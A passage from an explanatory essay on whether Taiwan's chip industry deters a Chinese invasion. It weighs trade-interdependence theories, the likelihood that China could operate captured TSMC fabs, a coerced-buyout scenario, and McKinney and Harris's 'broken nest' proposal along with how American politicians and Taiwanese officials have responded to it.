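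*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026) tests the idea on all international crises. A global value chain is a production process whose stages take place in different countries. The article examines which crises escalated, using qualitative comparative analysis. Researchers record which conditions were present in each case, group the cases with the same combination, and see which combinations go with the outcome. The result is a set of combinations rather than a single number, so we can't compare it directly with Feng and colleagues' 30%. The article concludes that global value chains, on the whole, promote peace, and that moving production back home can unintentionally make war more likely.

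Studying crises makes sense for Taiwan, where the dispute already exists and the question is whether it will become a war. But it misses quarrels that trade kept from becoming crises, so it may understate trade's effect. Ito's data offer some separate support for such an effect, since countries with closer supply-chain links had fewer disputes. This pattern, too, mostly disappeared when both states were authoritarian.

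In an essay for *War on the Rocks*, Pham and Scholten propose replacing the silicon shield with a "silicon testudo", named after the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields together. TSMC can't make its best chips without Dutch machines, German optics, Japanese chemicals and mostly American design software. They argue that if TSMC could do everything in Taiwan, its factories would be a reason to invade, because China could seize them and jump straight to the most advanced technology. In their view, TSMC's reliance on foreign suppliers makes such an invasion self-defeating.

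This is mainly an argument about r, the chance that China could keep captured fabs running, in the sum that compares attacking with waiting. For an oil field, r is close to 1, and dependence on a foreign supply may tempt a state to conquer the supplier. If r is close to zero for a leading-edge fab, dependence can only discourage an attack, because attacking would end the supply without replacing it. This seems to me the most useful part of Pham and Scholten's argument, because it explains why the same degree of dependence might cause one war and prevent another.

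A low r, however, does not change P or the deprivation motive, and an attacker who wants to stop production needs to break only one link in the supply chain. The suppliers could also punish China by refusing it machines, parts and software for its own fabs, but they have already used part of this threat. China can't buy EUV machines now, so threatening to withhold them after an invasion adds no deterrent. The suppliers could still cut off the older machines, maintenance and design software that China receives.

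Some researchers doubt that war would stop trade. According to *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce*, a paper from MIT's Security Studies Program, the opposing sides in most great-power wars since 1854 chose to keep trading. Russia went on selling Britain raw materials for its industry during the Crimean War. In a war over Taiwan, China might likewise keep more of its foreign trade than most forecasts of the war's costs assume. The fabs, however, would probably stop making chips even if no one banned their sale.

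### How export controls and reshoring weaken the restraint

Pham and Scholten warn that the United States is weakening the mutual dependence that discourages a war over Taiwan. Export controls push China to develop its own chipmaking machines and software, while subsidies for domestic chip factories reduce America's stake in Taiwan's. Each policy is reasonable for the country adopting it, but together they give both sides fewer reasons for restraint.

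They don't spell out a further danger. If China learned to make its own EUV machines and supplies, it would need Taiwan less (lowering L) and find it easier to run captured fabs (raising r). But a China with good fabs of its own would also have less to gain from TSMC's, which would lower W. The danger might be greatest when China could maintain advanced fabs but had not yet built enough of them.

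Pham and Scholten would keep export controls but limit them to technology with direct military uses, and would set expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them. They support building some fabs in friendly countries, but not trying to reproduce the whole supply chain inside the United States. A TSMC fab in Arizona still needs Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. They acknowledge that their advice assumes the risk of war is spread over many years. Someone who expected most of the danger soon might reasonably prefer to slow China down now. According to the assessments they cite, China is not expected to build a working EUV machine before 2030.

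Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, using an economic model in which two countries bargain over a dispute. Each government knows how much a war would hurt its own country but not how much it would hurt the other. The country with more to lose has to make concessions, so both governments have a reason to pretend that war would do them little harm. If both understate the harm too much, the talks fail and war follows. Trade makes war less likely by making it more harmful to both sides, but the side that depends more on the trade has to give up more to keep the peace.

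When Mayer and colleagues applied the model to the United States and China, they found that growing trade had made war less likely while shifting bargaining power towards China. In the mid-1990s, China was making concessions worth about 0.2% of American consumption, but by 2015 these had disappeared. Tariffs could restore some of America's bargaining power, but they would also raise the risk of war. In the main scenario, the best American tariff on Chinese goods was 8%, compared with 13% if the risk of war was ignored. The higher tariff made sense only if the chance of settling a dispute peacefully fell below 60%.

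These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model treats all other countries as neutral, so Taiwan plays no part in it, and it covers tariffs rather than refusals to sell particular chips. It does show that Pham and Scholten's worry doesn't require anyone to be irrational, since the same policy can make a country safer from pressure and more likely to end up at war.

### Leaders who expect the trade to end

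Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, thinks that trade restrains leaders only while they expect it to continue. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) discusses his book *Economic Interdependence and War* and includes his reply to three reviewers. In Copeland's example, a country with an economy of 100 units grows to 110 through trade. It specialises and stops making some of what it needs, so if a partner then cuts it off, its economy falls to 85 rather than back to 100. Its dependence is therefore the full drop of 25 units.

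Those 25 units can discourage war or encourage it, depending on what the country's leaders expect. If they think the trade will last, going to war means giving up 110. If they expect to be cut off, peace is worth only 85 to them, and a war that might secure the supply starts to look better. In our sum, L should therefore stand for the supply that Chinese leaders expect if they wait, which may be much less than today's.

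The reviewer Patrick Shea objected that a country can adapt to a cut-off and eventually get back to 100. Copeland replied that this is little comfort if its rivals have reached 120 or 130 in the meantime, because great powers care about their relative strength. Benjamin Fordham thought the theory was less new than Copeland claimed, since the cost of losing trade has always been a future cost. Gartzke makes much the same point. This is a fair criticism of the book's originality, but today's trade figures can still be a poor guide to what leaders think they have to lose, as the book warns.

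Copeland examines 40 cases of crisis or war between great powers from 1790 to 1991 and finds support for his theory in 86.7% of the cases in which he tests it. Fordham points out that this selection leaves out relationships that stayed peaceful, such as that between Britain and the United States after 1896. The cases can show that fear of losing trade often came before wars, but not how often the same fear led to no crisis or war.

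### Japan in 1941

The book's main case is Japan's decision to attack the United States. Japan had industrialised by importing raw materials and depended on oil that the United States and Britain controlled. In the 1930s, the Western powers increasingly closed their markets to Japan. Its efforts to secure supplies by force made it look more dangerous and gave the Western powers new reasons to restrict its trade. In the summer of 1941, the United States cut off Japan's oil.

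According to Copeland, Japan's government tried three times to negotiate an end to the embargo, and moved definitely towards war only in late November, when it was clear that President Roosevelt would not give way. Japan's leaders thought that their economy might eventually recover without American oil, but that by then the United States and the Soviet Union, which had plenty of their own, would have overtaken Japan in military power. Many of them chose war even though they expected to lose.

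Copeland also thinks that Japan would have used restored oil supplies to attack the Soviet Union, which was fighting for survival against Germany, and that Roosevelt kept the embargo to prevent this. If he is right, Japan would probably have attacked someone even without the embargo, and the loss of oil mainly determined whom. That makes the case weaker evidence that cutting off trade causes war. Fordham adds that assassinations and other pressures had already removed more cautious people from Japan's leadership. A different group of leaders might have accepted the loss of oil.

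In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) draw a related lesson from the Second World War. A strong state may try to hold back a weaker one's growth because it fears for its own future security, and the weaker state may then prefer war to being held back.

Copeland (2022) wrote in *When Trade Leads to War* that China's hopes of catching up with the United States depended on Taiwanese chips, as Japan's position had depended on oil. Chinese leaders might decide to take the island, he wrote, if they expected to lose access to the chips. He cited a prominent Chinese economist who had said in June 2022 that China should invade to secure the chip factories if the United States imposed sanctions like those on Russia. But he also saw signs of restraint. When the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan that August, China fired missiles and restricted imports of Taiwanese farm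 products, but not chips. He advised the United States to promise China continued access to Taiwan's chips while denying it the machines to make them.

Two months later, Washington did the opposite and restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. China has not attacked in the four years since, whereas Japan attacked about four months after losing American oil. This is only weak evidence against Copeland, because China kept access to many other Taiwanese chips and had time to build up its own industry. A complete cut-off would be a stronger test of his theory. China also has less reason to hurry than Japan did. Japan's ships and aircraft burned oil, so each month of the embargo brought its navy closer to being unable to sail, but the chips China already owns will keep working for years, even as they fall behind newer ones.

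Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 fits both theories. Pham and Scholten note that Russia could redirect its energy exports, and Copeland thinks Russia also feared losing its energy leverage over Ukraine and Europe.

Japan and China differ most in what each could hope to capture. When Japan went to war, it could replace the oil it had lost by seizing the fields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. Dutch engineers wrecked wells and refineries before the Japanese arrived, but Japan had restored much of the production by 1943. A conqueror can repair an oil well with its own crews and equipment, but to run a leading-edge fab, China would need machines, parts and chemicals from the countries that had embargoed it. If China couldn't get them, losing access to Taiwan's chips would give it one less reason to keep the peace, but conquering Taiwan wouldn't get the chips back.

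## Whether China could run captured fabs

In a CNN interview in the summer of 2022, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force" because an invasion would make its factories inoperable. According to NBC Bay Area, he said the fabs depend on a "real-time connection" with Europe, Japan and the United States for everything from chemicals and spare parts to engineering software and fault diagnosis. Within days, Taiwan's economics minister told reporters that Liu was right, the Taipei Times reported.

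Liu was saying that r, in the sum comparing attack with waiting, is close to zero. Many people agree, but most of them have an interest in others believing it. TSMC and Taiwan's government want China to believe it. According to Tom's Hardware, Taiwan's National Security Bureau took the same view when it dismissed the broken nest proposal. Christopher McCallion of Defense Priorities, who opposes fighting a war for Taiwan's chips, calls the captured industry a "hollow prize", and his case would be weaker if China could seize a working one. The claim may still be true, but it needs checking against what a fab consumes.

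McCallion argues mainly that suppliers could refuse to deal with an occupier. He cites an industry report that found at least 50 points in the chip supply chain where production is heavily concentrated in one region, most of them in the United States or allied countries. Without new equipment, even an undamaged fab would soon fall behind its foreign competitors.

### Lithography machines and their upkeep

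The fabs' EUV machines all come from ASML. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML buys from about 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). Two German suppliers are especially hard to replace: Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, and TRUMPF, which makes the lasers that power the light source.

People familiar with ASML's machines told Bloomberg in May 2024 that the machines "quickly" stop working without the company's spare parts, but did not say how many weeks or months that would take, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Bangkok Post. Andrew Buss, an analyst at the research firm IDC, also thought the machines would not last long without ASML, according to *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024).

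The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would stop foreign companies from servicing chipmaking machines in China's advanced fabs. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts think these machines would all be inoperable within a year. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) says only that China would struggle to keep its lithography machines running. Both refer to deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV, because China has no EUV machines from ASML. EUV machines are more complicated, so they would probably fail sooner.

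ChinaTalk also gives reasons to expect a slower decline. ASML's service engineers in China are mostly local people, who would still be there if the company left and could charge a premium for their skills. The same is probably true in Taiwan, where TSMC already does some routine maintenance itself. Parts are a harder problem than labour. A Beijing company might be able to supply replacement lasers for DUV machines, and unauthorised makers of spare parts are common in the industry, but only Zeiss makes the mirrors for EUV machines. TrendForce adds that outside repairers would struggle to reproduce the toolmakers' software and settings.

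An occupier could take parts from some machines to keep others going, as Russian airlines did with Western aircraft after 2022. TSMC has ordered more EUV machines than any other chipmaker, so the occupier would have many to strip. This might keep a shrinking number working for a year or two, but that is a guess, because nobody has tried to run an EUV machine for long against its maker's wishes.

### Remote disabling

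The same Bloomberg report said that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable EUV machines remotely if China invaded. This part of the report relies entirely on unnamed sources. Two of them said American officials had privately expressed concern about the consequences of an attack on Taiwan. Two others said the Dutch government had asked ASML about the threat and that the company had reassured officials it could shut the machines down remotely. The Netherlands had also run simulations of an invasion to assess the risks.

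Nobody has confirmed the remote shut-off on the record. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and the White House and two American departments did not respond. ASML confirmed at the time that its machines need a lot of maintenance. It also says publicly that its software controls all its lithography machines. That makes a remote shut-off plausible, but TNW's *Chip wars* (2024) considered it uncertain whether ASML can do this.

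Frans-Paul van der Putten, a China analyst at the Dutch research institute Clingendael, told the news site IO+ that ASML's machines don't function without the company's maintenance. ASML could therefore stop them by withholding maintenance. He is probably right over a period of several years, and r would then be low whether or not Bloomberg's sources were right. A remote shut-off matters more in the first months, when an occupier could otherwise keep producing chips with the parts and chemicals already in the building. China could still study the machines after a shut-off.

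### Other tools, software and chemicals

A fab also needs deposition tools to lay thin films of material on the wafer, etching tools to remove some of it, and inspection tools to detect defects. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are among the main suppliers. China's own fabs provide some evidence of what happens when a fab loses these companies' help. American rules of October 2022 restricted technical assistance as well as machines, and American toolmakers are no longer allowed to service equipment in China's most advanced fabs. Four years later those fabs continue to make chips. But ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron still help them, and an occupier of Taiwan would probably lose that help too.

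China could also replace these tools more easily than lithography machines. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the standard needed for advanced chips, but that China would struggle to make enough of them quickly. James (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that China's makers of these tools now outsell KLA. This reflects their size more than their quality, since KLA mostly makes inspection equipment. Fitting Chinese tools into a TSMC production line would still take time, because engineers adjust hundreds of steps to suit the particular machines used.

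Losing design software would hurt more slowly. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens supply most of it, according to Pham and Scholten. Designers need the software to create a new chip, but a fab can keep making an existing one without it. In principle, an occupier could therefore keep producing Nvidia's current processors without permission, though those processors would still need advanced memory from foreign companies.

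Chemicals could run out much sooner. A handful of mostly Japanese companies supply photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print patterns on wafers, and other specialised chemicals. In 2022 Nikkei Asia investigated the hundreds of materials, gases and replaceable parts used in chip production, and a consultant told its reporters that even 70 to 80% self-reliance would be extremely hard for a country to reach. China makes some of these materials for its older fabs, but a leading-edge fab needs purer ones, and a small impurity can ruin a whole batch of wafers.

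The best real example of a chipmaker being cut off from foreign suppliers is Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip company founded in 2016 with $5.6 billion of mostly public money. In October 2018, the United States banned exports to it over alleged theft of trade secrets. Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018) reported that American toolmakers recalled their engineers and that ASML's staff left within days, abandoning work on a second production line. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported that the company was running out of imported materials and was due to stop production by March 2019, about five months after the ban.

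Jinhua was a newcomer trying to build up production, so it had little experience. TSMC's fabs have seasoned staff and probably larger stocks. But Jinhua was making older kinds of chips with older machines, in peacetime, with Chinese state support and undamaged buildings. Five months is therefore a reasonable rough estimate of how long a leading-edge fab might run on its stocks, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

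### Power and people

Electricity is the one input on the list that China could provide. Taiwan depends on imported fuel, and in July 2026 Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, warned that an interruption could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economics ministry replied that the island's chip supply chain is resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). After a conquest, China would control the ports and could import as much fuel as the power stations needed.

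By then, though, the fabs might already have lost power during the fighting. McCallion quotes a 2021 USCC report, which warned that uncontrolled shutdowns would damage a fab's equipment and that repairing or replacing it would take "months or years", depending on the machine. The replacements would have to come from the same foreign suppliers, so a blackout could end production for good under an embargo.

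The engineers might not cooperate either. Jinhua had relied on about 300 engineers from the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, and more than 200 of them had gone home by early 2019. TSMC's staff would already be in Taiwan, and an occupier could make it hard for them to leave. Gabriel Collins and Andrew Erickson, writing for the Baker Institute, doubt that this would be enough, arguing that force is better at stopping people from acting than at making them work well. Chipmaking requires great precision, so even a modest loss of effort or a little quiet sabotage could devastate output.

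Those who expect TSMC's engineers to refuse to work for China may be too confident. Most engineers have families and mortgages, and many would probably go back to work for whoever paid them, especially if resistance had collapsed quickly. TSMC's methods also depend on large teams, so China might need only a cooperative majority in each. Still, an occupier could not tell sabotage from an honest mistake, and both are more likely in a fab that has lost its suppliers' help.

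### What capture would still bring

Older production lines would be easier to run. Processes older than 7 nanometres bring in just over a fifth of TSMC's wafer revenue, and other Taiwanese companies, such as UMC, make only older chips. These lines use DUV machines, which Chinese engineers know well. China imported about 180 of them between 2021 and 2024, according to Low and colleagues. But an embargo would affect these lines too, and China has already built many fabs of this kind, so more of them would add less to W than one would expect from their number.

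The captured DUV machines might be worth more than the chips they were making. Immersion DUV machines, the most precise kind, can make chips down to 7 nanometres by printing a layer in several passes. That is China's most advanced node in production, and Low and colleagues say that China can't expand its 7-nanometre output without importing more machines, which requires Dutch permission. The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments* reports that Huawei plans to have some of its AI chips made by Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry. It also reports that Hua Hong's sister company is developing a 7-nanometre process with help from a Huawei-backed toolmaker. Taiwan's DUV machines would be useful to such companies if China could maintain them.

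Capture would also give China whatever chips were on the island. Making a chip involves more than 500 stages and takes four to six months, according to Microwave Journal, so Taiwan's plants always hold several months' worth of unfinished chips. These are worth little if the plants stop. Finished chips are more valuable because they need nothing more from the suppliers. If TSMC makes about 94% of the world's AI chips, a month's stock of finished ones would be roughly 8% of a year's world production, more than Huawei's share for all of 2025 (about 6%). The real stock is probably smaller, since customers want their chips quickly and would rush to fly them out if war looked likely.

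Finally, China would have EUV machines to study. StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors* recounts how former ASML engineers in Shenzhen built a prototype EUV machine, finished in early 2025, using parts from older ASML machines. Dozens of complete machines, along with the people who maintain them, would be far more useful than second-hand parts. But studying a component doesn't always teach a country to make it. China could measure a Zeiss mirror perfectly without learning how to polish one, and TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’* describes the mirrors as one of the project's biggest hurdles.

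### China's progress on its own machines

As China gets better at making lithography machines, captured ones would become easier for it to maintain. The government wants the Shenzhen prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. James reports that the prototype had produced no working chips by August 2026.

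In October 2026 the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex unveiled a light source for EUV machines. According to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, the company says 90% of the light source's components are Chinese, but mass production is still three to five years away. The light source produces 15 watts, while those in ASML's commercial machines produce hundreds. Experts interviewed by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean specialist, suspected that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. He said a simpler Chinese lithography machine had caused excitement a few years earlier, but he had yet to hear of a factory using it for mass production.

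China is further along with DUV. A Shanghai company has delivered its first five immersion machines, and a fab is testing them for 28-nanometre chips, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). James compares China's output of five machines a year with ASML's 130.

Low and colleagues use ASML's history to suggest starting estimates for when Chinese-made machines will be in large-scale commercial use: the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, both to be adjusted for China's circumstances. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, and commercial production with them began in 2019. Adding those 13 years to China's 2025 prototype gives 2038. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about China and predicts fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. His EUV forecast is compatible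 with theirs, since ASML's machines were pre-commercial for 13 years.

China may need less time than ASML did. It knows which approach works, has generous state funding, and has hired people who have done the work before. AI may also speed up the engineering. China could learn to make many of the spare parts for captured fabs before it could build a competitive machine, so r could rise noticeably in the early 2030s even if the forecasts for complete EUV machines are right.

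### Gaining control without an invasion

All of this assumes that suppliers refuse to deal with the fabs' new owner. Collins and Erickson describe a way China might avoid that. In their scenario, set in 2027, China holds months of live-fire exercises around Taiwan and requires ships and aircraft to stop for inspection on the Chinese side. Xi personally assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that shipments to and from the fabs are safe, as are deliveries of coal and gas to the power stations that serve them. Other trade dries up because insurers warn shippers to stay away.

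TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state investors then offer to buy 51% of the company, which would cost about $153 billion at the lower price. China will guarantee safe passage to the island if TSMC and Taiwan's government accept, but the exercises may continue if they refuse.

The fabs would still be running and no foreign army would be in them. The United States could ban the sale of new tools to TSMC, but Collins and Erickson think its allies, and many American companies, might refuse to go along because losing the chips would hurt them badly. They compare this with the West's reluctance to block Russian oil after the invasion of Ukraine, and consider TSMC several times more important to the world economy than Russia's oil industry. China could encourage the allies and companies to refuse by continuing to sell chips to everyone.

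Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, found some support for this in an exercise run by RAND, an American research organisation. People from the US government and from industries that use chips played through two scenarios in which China quarantined Taiwan. In one, Taiwan gave in peacefully and TSMC came under Chinese control. The government players wanted strong action, but the industry players wanted to keep buying and worried more about rash American restrictions than about Chinese control of TSMC. In the other, Taiwan resisted and almost all of the most advanced chips disappeared from the market. The exercise ruled out war and was not meant to give definitive results, but it suggests that suppliers would treat a peaceful takeover very differently from a conquest.

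Collins and Erickson call their scenario unlikely but very dangerous. Taiwan's government could block the sale by taking a "golden share" in TSMC, a special holding with a veto over takeovers. American regulators could refuse to recognise share sales made under military pressure, which would matter because Americans own much of TSMC's stock. The engineers might be as reluctant to work for a Chinese owner as for an occupying army. Taiwan's voters may be the largest obstacle, since a government that sold TSMC under threat would struggle to survive the next election.

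### Which parts of W are within reach

For China to run leading-edge fabs after an invasion, the fabs would have to survive, suppliers would have to resume supplying them, and enough engineers would have to work properly. If the chances of these are 30%, 20% and 50%, each assuming the previous conditions are met, multiplying them gives an r of 3%. For a forced sale that Taiwan had already accepted, chances of 95%, 50% and 60% would give an r of about 29%. These chances are guesses, but they show how much depends on the suppliers. If suppliers were certain to return after an invasion, r would rise from 3% to 15%.

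Supplier governments might eventually relent. With chips scarce worldwide, they would be tempted by a Chinese offer to reopen the fabs, and CNAS notes that even in peacetime no ally wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market. But the machines would deteriorate while the governments debated what to do.

The estimate of r that matters is that of Chinese leaders, and they may be more optimistic. Generals could promise them a quick victory with little damage, and officials could exaggerate China's progress on chipmaking tools.

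China could probably seize any finished chips left on the island, machines to study, and some older production lines, perhaps including extra capacity for 7-nanometre chips. The finished chips would be a one-off gain, and the rest would take years to bring benefits. For now, China almost certainly could not steadily produce leading-edge chips or develop new generations, which requires close work with the foreign toolmakers. Since the newer processes bring in most of TSMC's wafer revenue, an invader would probably lose most of the industry's value.

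## The broken nest proposal and who has taken it up

An invader would probably lose most of the value of Taiwan's chip industry even if nobody set out to destroy it, but Chinese leaders might not believe this. In November 2021, Jared McKinney, who teaches at an Air Force university, and Peter Harris, who teaches at Colorado State University, proposed removing that doubt by having Taiwan plan to destroy TSMC's fabs and tell Beijing in advance. Their article appeared in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College, and was the college's most downloaded paper of the year, according to Data Center Dynamics. McKinney said in a podcast that December that they spoke only for themselves, but many people have since mistaken their proposal for American policy.

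### Relying less on American forces

McKinney and Harris begin by questioning whether American threats to defend Taiwan are credible. In 1996 President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the region during a crisis over Taiwan. The show of force worked, but it also persuaded China to spend heavily on missiles that can hit carriers. The United States might now lose a war over the island, and even a victory would be ruinous, so Chinese leaders have good reason to doubt that an American president would fight. If their intelligence services told them that the president wouldn't, an invasion could be a rational choice.

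Washington could send more forces to the region, but China would respond in kind and has the advantage of being closer. Washington could also threaten to bomb the Chinese mainland, as the American AirSea Battle concept envisaged, but that would risk nuclear war. McKinney and Harris prefer threats that Taiwan and the United States could carry out without a war between great powers. They accept that China could probably take the island, and hope to make the consequences bad enough to deter it from trying for about the next ten years.

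### The package of penalties

The fabs are only one part of the proposal, which includes the following penalties:

- Taiwan would buy weapons suited to resisting a landing, such as sea mines and truck-mounted missiles, and prepare for civil disobedience and guerrilla war after a defeat. China might even have to expect violence on the mainland.
- Taiwan would destroy TSMC's fabs.
- The United States and its allies would offer refuge to Taiwan's chip engineers and plan their evacuation in advance.
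- Taiwan would prepare to fire cruise and ballistic missiles at chip factories on the mainland, including SMIC's in Shanghai.
- The United States would lead a ban on chip exports to China, planned beforehand with South Korea and other allies, along with wider sanctions and political isolation.
- The United States might signal that an attack would give Japan, South Korea and Australia a "green light" to build nuclear weapons.

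McKinney and Harris write that none of these penalties would deter an invasion on its own, though most later participants in the debate have ignored this point. They chose the penalties to threaten other things that the Chinese Communist Party wants, such as economic growth, calm at home and secure borders. They think the full package would prevent the party from meeting its targets for modernising the country by 2035 and 2049.

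Resistance, sanctions and hostile neighbours all raise C in the calculation comparing attack with waiting. Destroying the fabs reduces r to zero and makes the loss of L certain. In 2021 McKinney and Harris relied mainly on L. They expected the loss of TSMC's chips to paralyse China's high-tech industries in the middle of a war and to hurt its economy for years afterwards. Their threat, like the silicon shield, therefore relied on China's dependence on TSMC's chips, and every restriction on selling chips to China weakens both.

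Evacuating the engineers is meant both to keep them from China and to preserve the expertise needed for rebuilding. McKinney pointed out in the podcast that a fab can be rebuilt in time if the people who know how to run it survive. The threat of a nuclear-armed Japan might worry Beijing more than the loss of the fabs, since China could eventually build its own chip industry but could do little about Japanese nuclear weapons.

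### The proverb and Mao's remark

The name comes from a Chinese proverb: "Beneath a broken nest, how can there be any whole eggs?" It usually means that when a household or state falls, the people in it can't expect to escape. McKinney and Harris use the nest to stand for Taiwan. It benefits China, the United States and the region as long as it stays whole, but an invader would get the island without what made it valuable.

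They want Taiwan to become "unwantable", a word they adapt from Mao Zedong. In October 1975 Mao told Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, that Taiwan might return to China in a hundred years. If the Americans sent it back now, he said, he wouldn't want it, "because it's not wantable". He explained that the island was full of counter-revolutionaries.

The remark shows that a Chinese leader could put off unification when it suited him, but it is weak support for threatening the fabs. Mao objected to the islanders' politics, not their economy. He also gave up little by waiting, because he had no means of taking the island. McKinney himself says in ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion* that a Chinese invasion could not have succeeded at any time between the mid-1950s and about 2004.

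### An automatic trigger

The threat works only if Chinese leaders believe it, and they might expect Taiwan's government not to carry it out, since the fabs are the centre of the island's economy. McKinney and Harris suggest that Taiwan's leaders could promise publicly never to let an enemy capture the fabs, which would make it politically damaging to break their word. They also suggest that Taiwan could build an automatic mechanism that would go off once an invasion "was confirmed". In the podcast, McKinney called it a device to destroy the physical equipment in the foundries.

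"Broken Nest" doesn't specify who would confirm the invasion, how much the automatic device would destroy, or whether anyone could stop it. If the trigger needed a minister's approval, it wouldn't really be automatic, but without that approval a false alarm could destroy the fabs. ASML can reportedly shut off its machines remotely, which would avoid some of the danger because it does no physical damage, but would leave the decision with a Dutch company.

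### The offer that goes with the threats

McKinney and Harris sum up their strategy as "if war, a broken nest; if peace, a tolerable status quo." The second half is meant to reduce what they call China's cost of restraint, and therefore P. Washington would state clearly that Taiwan's status is undetermined and that it has no plans to support an independent Taiwanese state, while still opposing any use of force. It could also withdraw from some vulnerable bases in Japan, but only after the penalties were in place, so that China wouldn't see an opportunity in the meantime.

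This offer matters most when Chinese leaders fear losing Taiwan for good, but the strategy's threats undermine it. To make the threats believable, Taiwan and the United States would have to plan demolition, evacuation and guerrilla war together, and fairly openly. To Beijing, this planning would look much like the alliance that Washington was promising not to revive.

### American politicians change the proposal

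McKinney and Harris proposed that Taiwan itself destroy the fabs. They also wrote that the strategy depends on the United States doing nothing that China's leaders would see as an act of war. The best-known Americans to take up the idea have instead talked as if the United States would destroy the fabs, or at least have a say in it.

Robert O'Brien was national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term. After leaving office, he told a conference on 10 November 2022 that he didn't think the United States "would ever allow" China to take the factories intact, according to Army Technology's *US Won’t Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers*. He went further in an interview reported on 13 March 2023 in Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan’s chip plants if China invades*, saying the United States and its allies were "never going to let those factories fall into Chinese hands". He compared destroying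 the plants to Britain's attack on the French fleet in 1940. When the interviewer asked whether the plants would be gone, he replied, "I can't imagine they'd be intact."

After media reports that America would blow up TSMC, O'Brien clarified three times that only the Chinese Communist Party would really destroy Taiwan and the company, according to yam News' *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with his comparison to the French fleet, which Britain, France's former ally, attacked to keep it out of German hands.

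At a Milken Institute conference in California on 2 May 2023, Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, was asked how American chip policy might deter China. He suggested telling Beijing, "if you invade Taiwan, we're going to blow up TSMC", Taiwan News reported. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official on the same panel, objected that this would cost the world economy two trillion dollars in the first year.

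A clip of Moulton's remark that spread on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, left out important context. According to FTV News' *美議員"炸台積電"說法瘋傳* (2023), Moulton had stressed that he wasn't recommending the idea, only reporting that American policymakers had discussed it. Cofacts, a volunteer fact-checking site in Taiwan, adds that he said Congress had reached no consensus. Moulton also worried that American chip factories might lead China to think the United States no longer needed Taiwan and wouldn't defend it.

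Elbridge Colby has been the most insistent of the three. He helped write the Pentagon's defence strategy during Trump's first term and was outside government when he posted about TSMC on social media. In May 2023 he wrote that it would be "insane to let TSMC fall into China's hands untouched". He also rejected the idea that the choice was Taiwan's alone: "Sorry but that's not just a Taiwanese decision." In 2024 he wrote, "Disabling or destroying TSMC is table stakes if China is taking over Taiwan", meaning the least the United States should do.

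Trump then nominated him as under secretary of defense for policy. At his confirmation hearing in March 2025, Colby said that Taiwan's fall "would be a disaster for American interests" and that the island should spend closer to 10% of its GDP on defence, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. He also called Taiwan "very important" to the United States but not an "existential" interest, according to Brookings. He held the post by March 2026. He wrote his posts about TSMC before his appointment, so they are evidence of what a senior official has believed but don't commit the government to anything.

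### Whether any government has adopted it

No government has publicly adopted the proposal. The closest thing to official planning that has come to light is for evacuating Taiwan's chip engineers. According to Army Technology, Bloomberg reported on 7 October 2022 that plans for the worst case included such an evacuation, citing an unnamed American official. Secret plans to destroy the fabs may exist. Semafor's interviewer thought O'Brien would probably know of any, but O'Brien didn't say there was one. Such a plan couldn't deter an invasion if China didn't know about it, though it might still destroy the fabs.

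The idea has nevertheless circulated in Taiwan as a supposed American decision. In September 2022, an online video with machine-read narration claimed that Janet Yellen, then treasury secretary, had confirmed that the United States would destroy TSMC. The Taiwan FactCheck Center found no such statement, and MrOrz, a contributor to Cofacts, traced the story to the two scholars' article. The yam News report of August 2026 repeats the mistake, opening with the claim that the American side has declared since 2021 that it would destroy the company.

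### Taiwan's answers

Taiwan's officials have rejected the idea. On 12 October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, the head of the National Security Bureau, told legislators that Taiwan had no plans to destroy TSMC's plants or evacuate its engineers. He thought demolition was unnecessary. Even if China got hold of "the golden hen", he said, "it won't be able to lay golden eggs", because cutting off foreign components would stop production.

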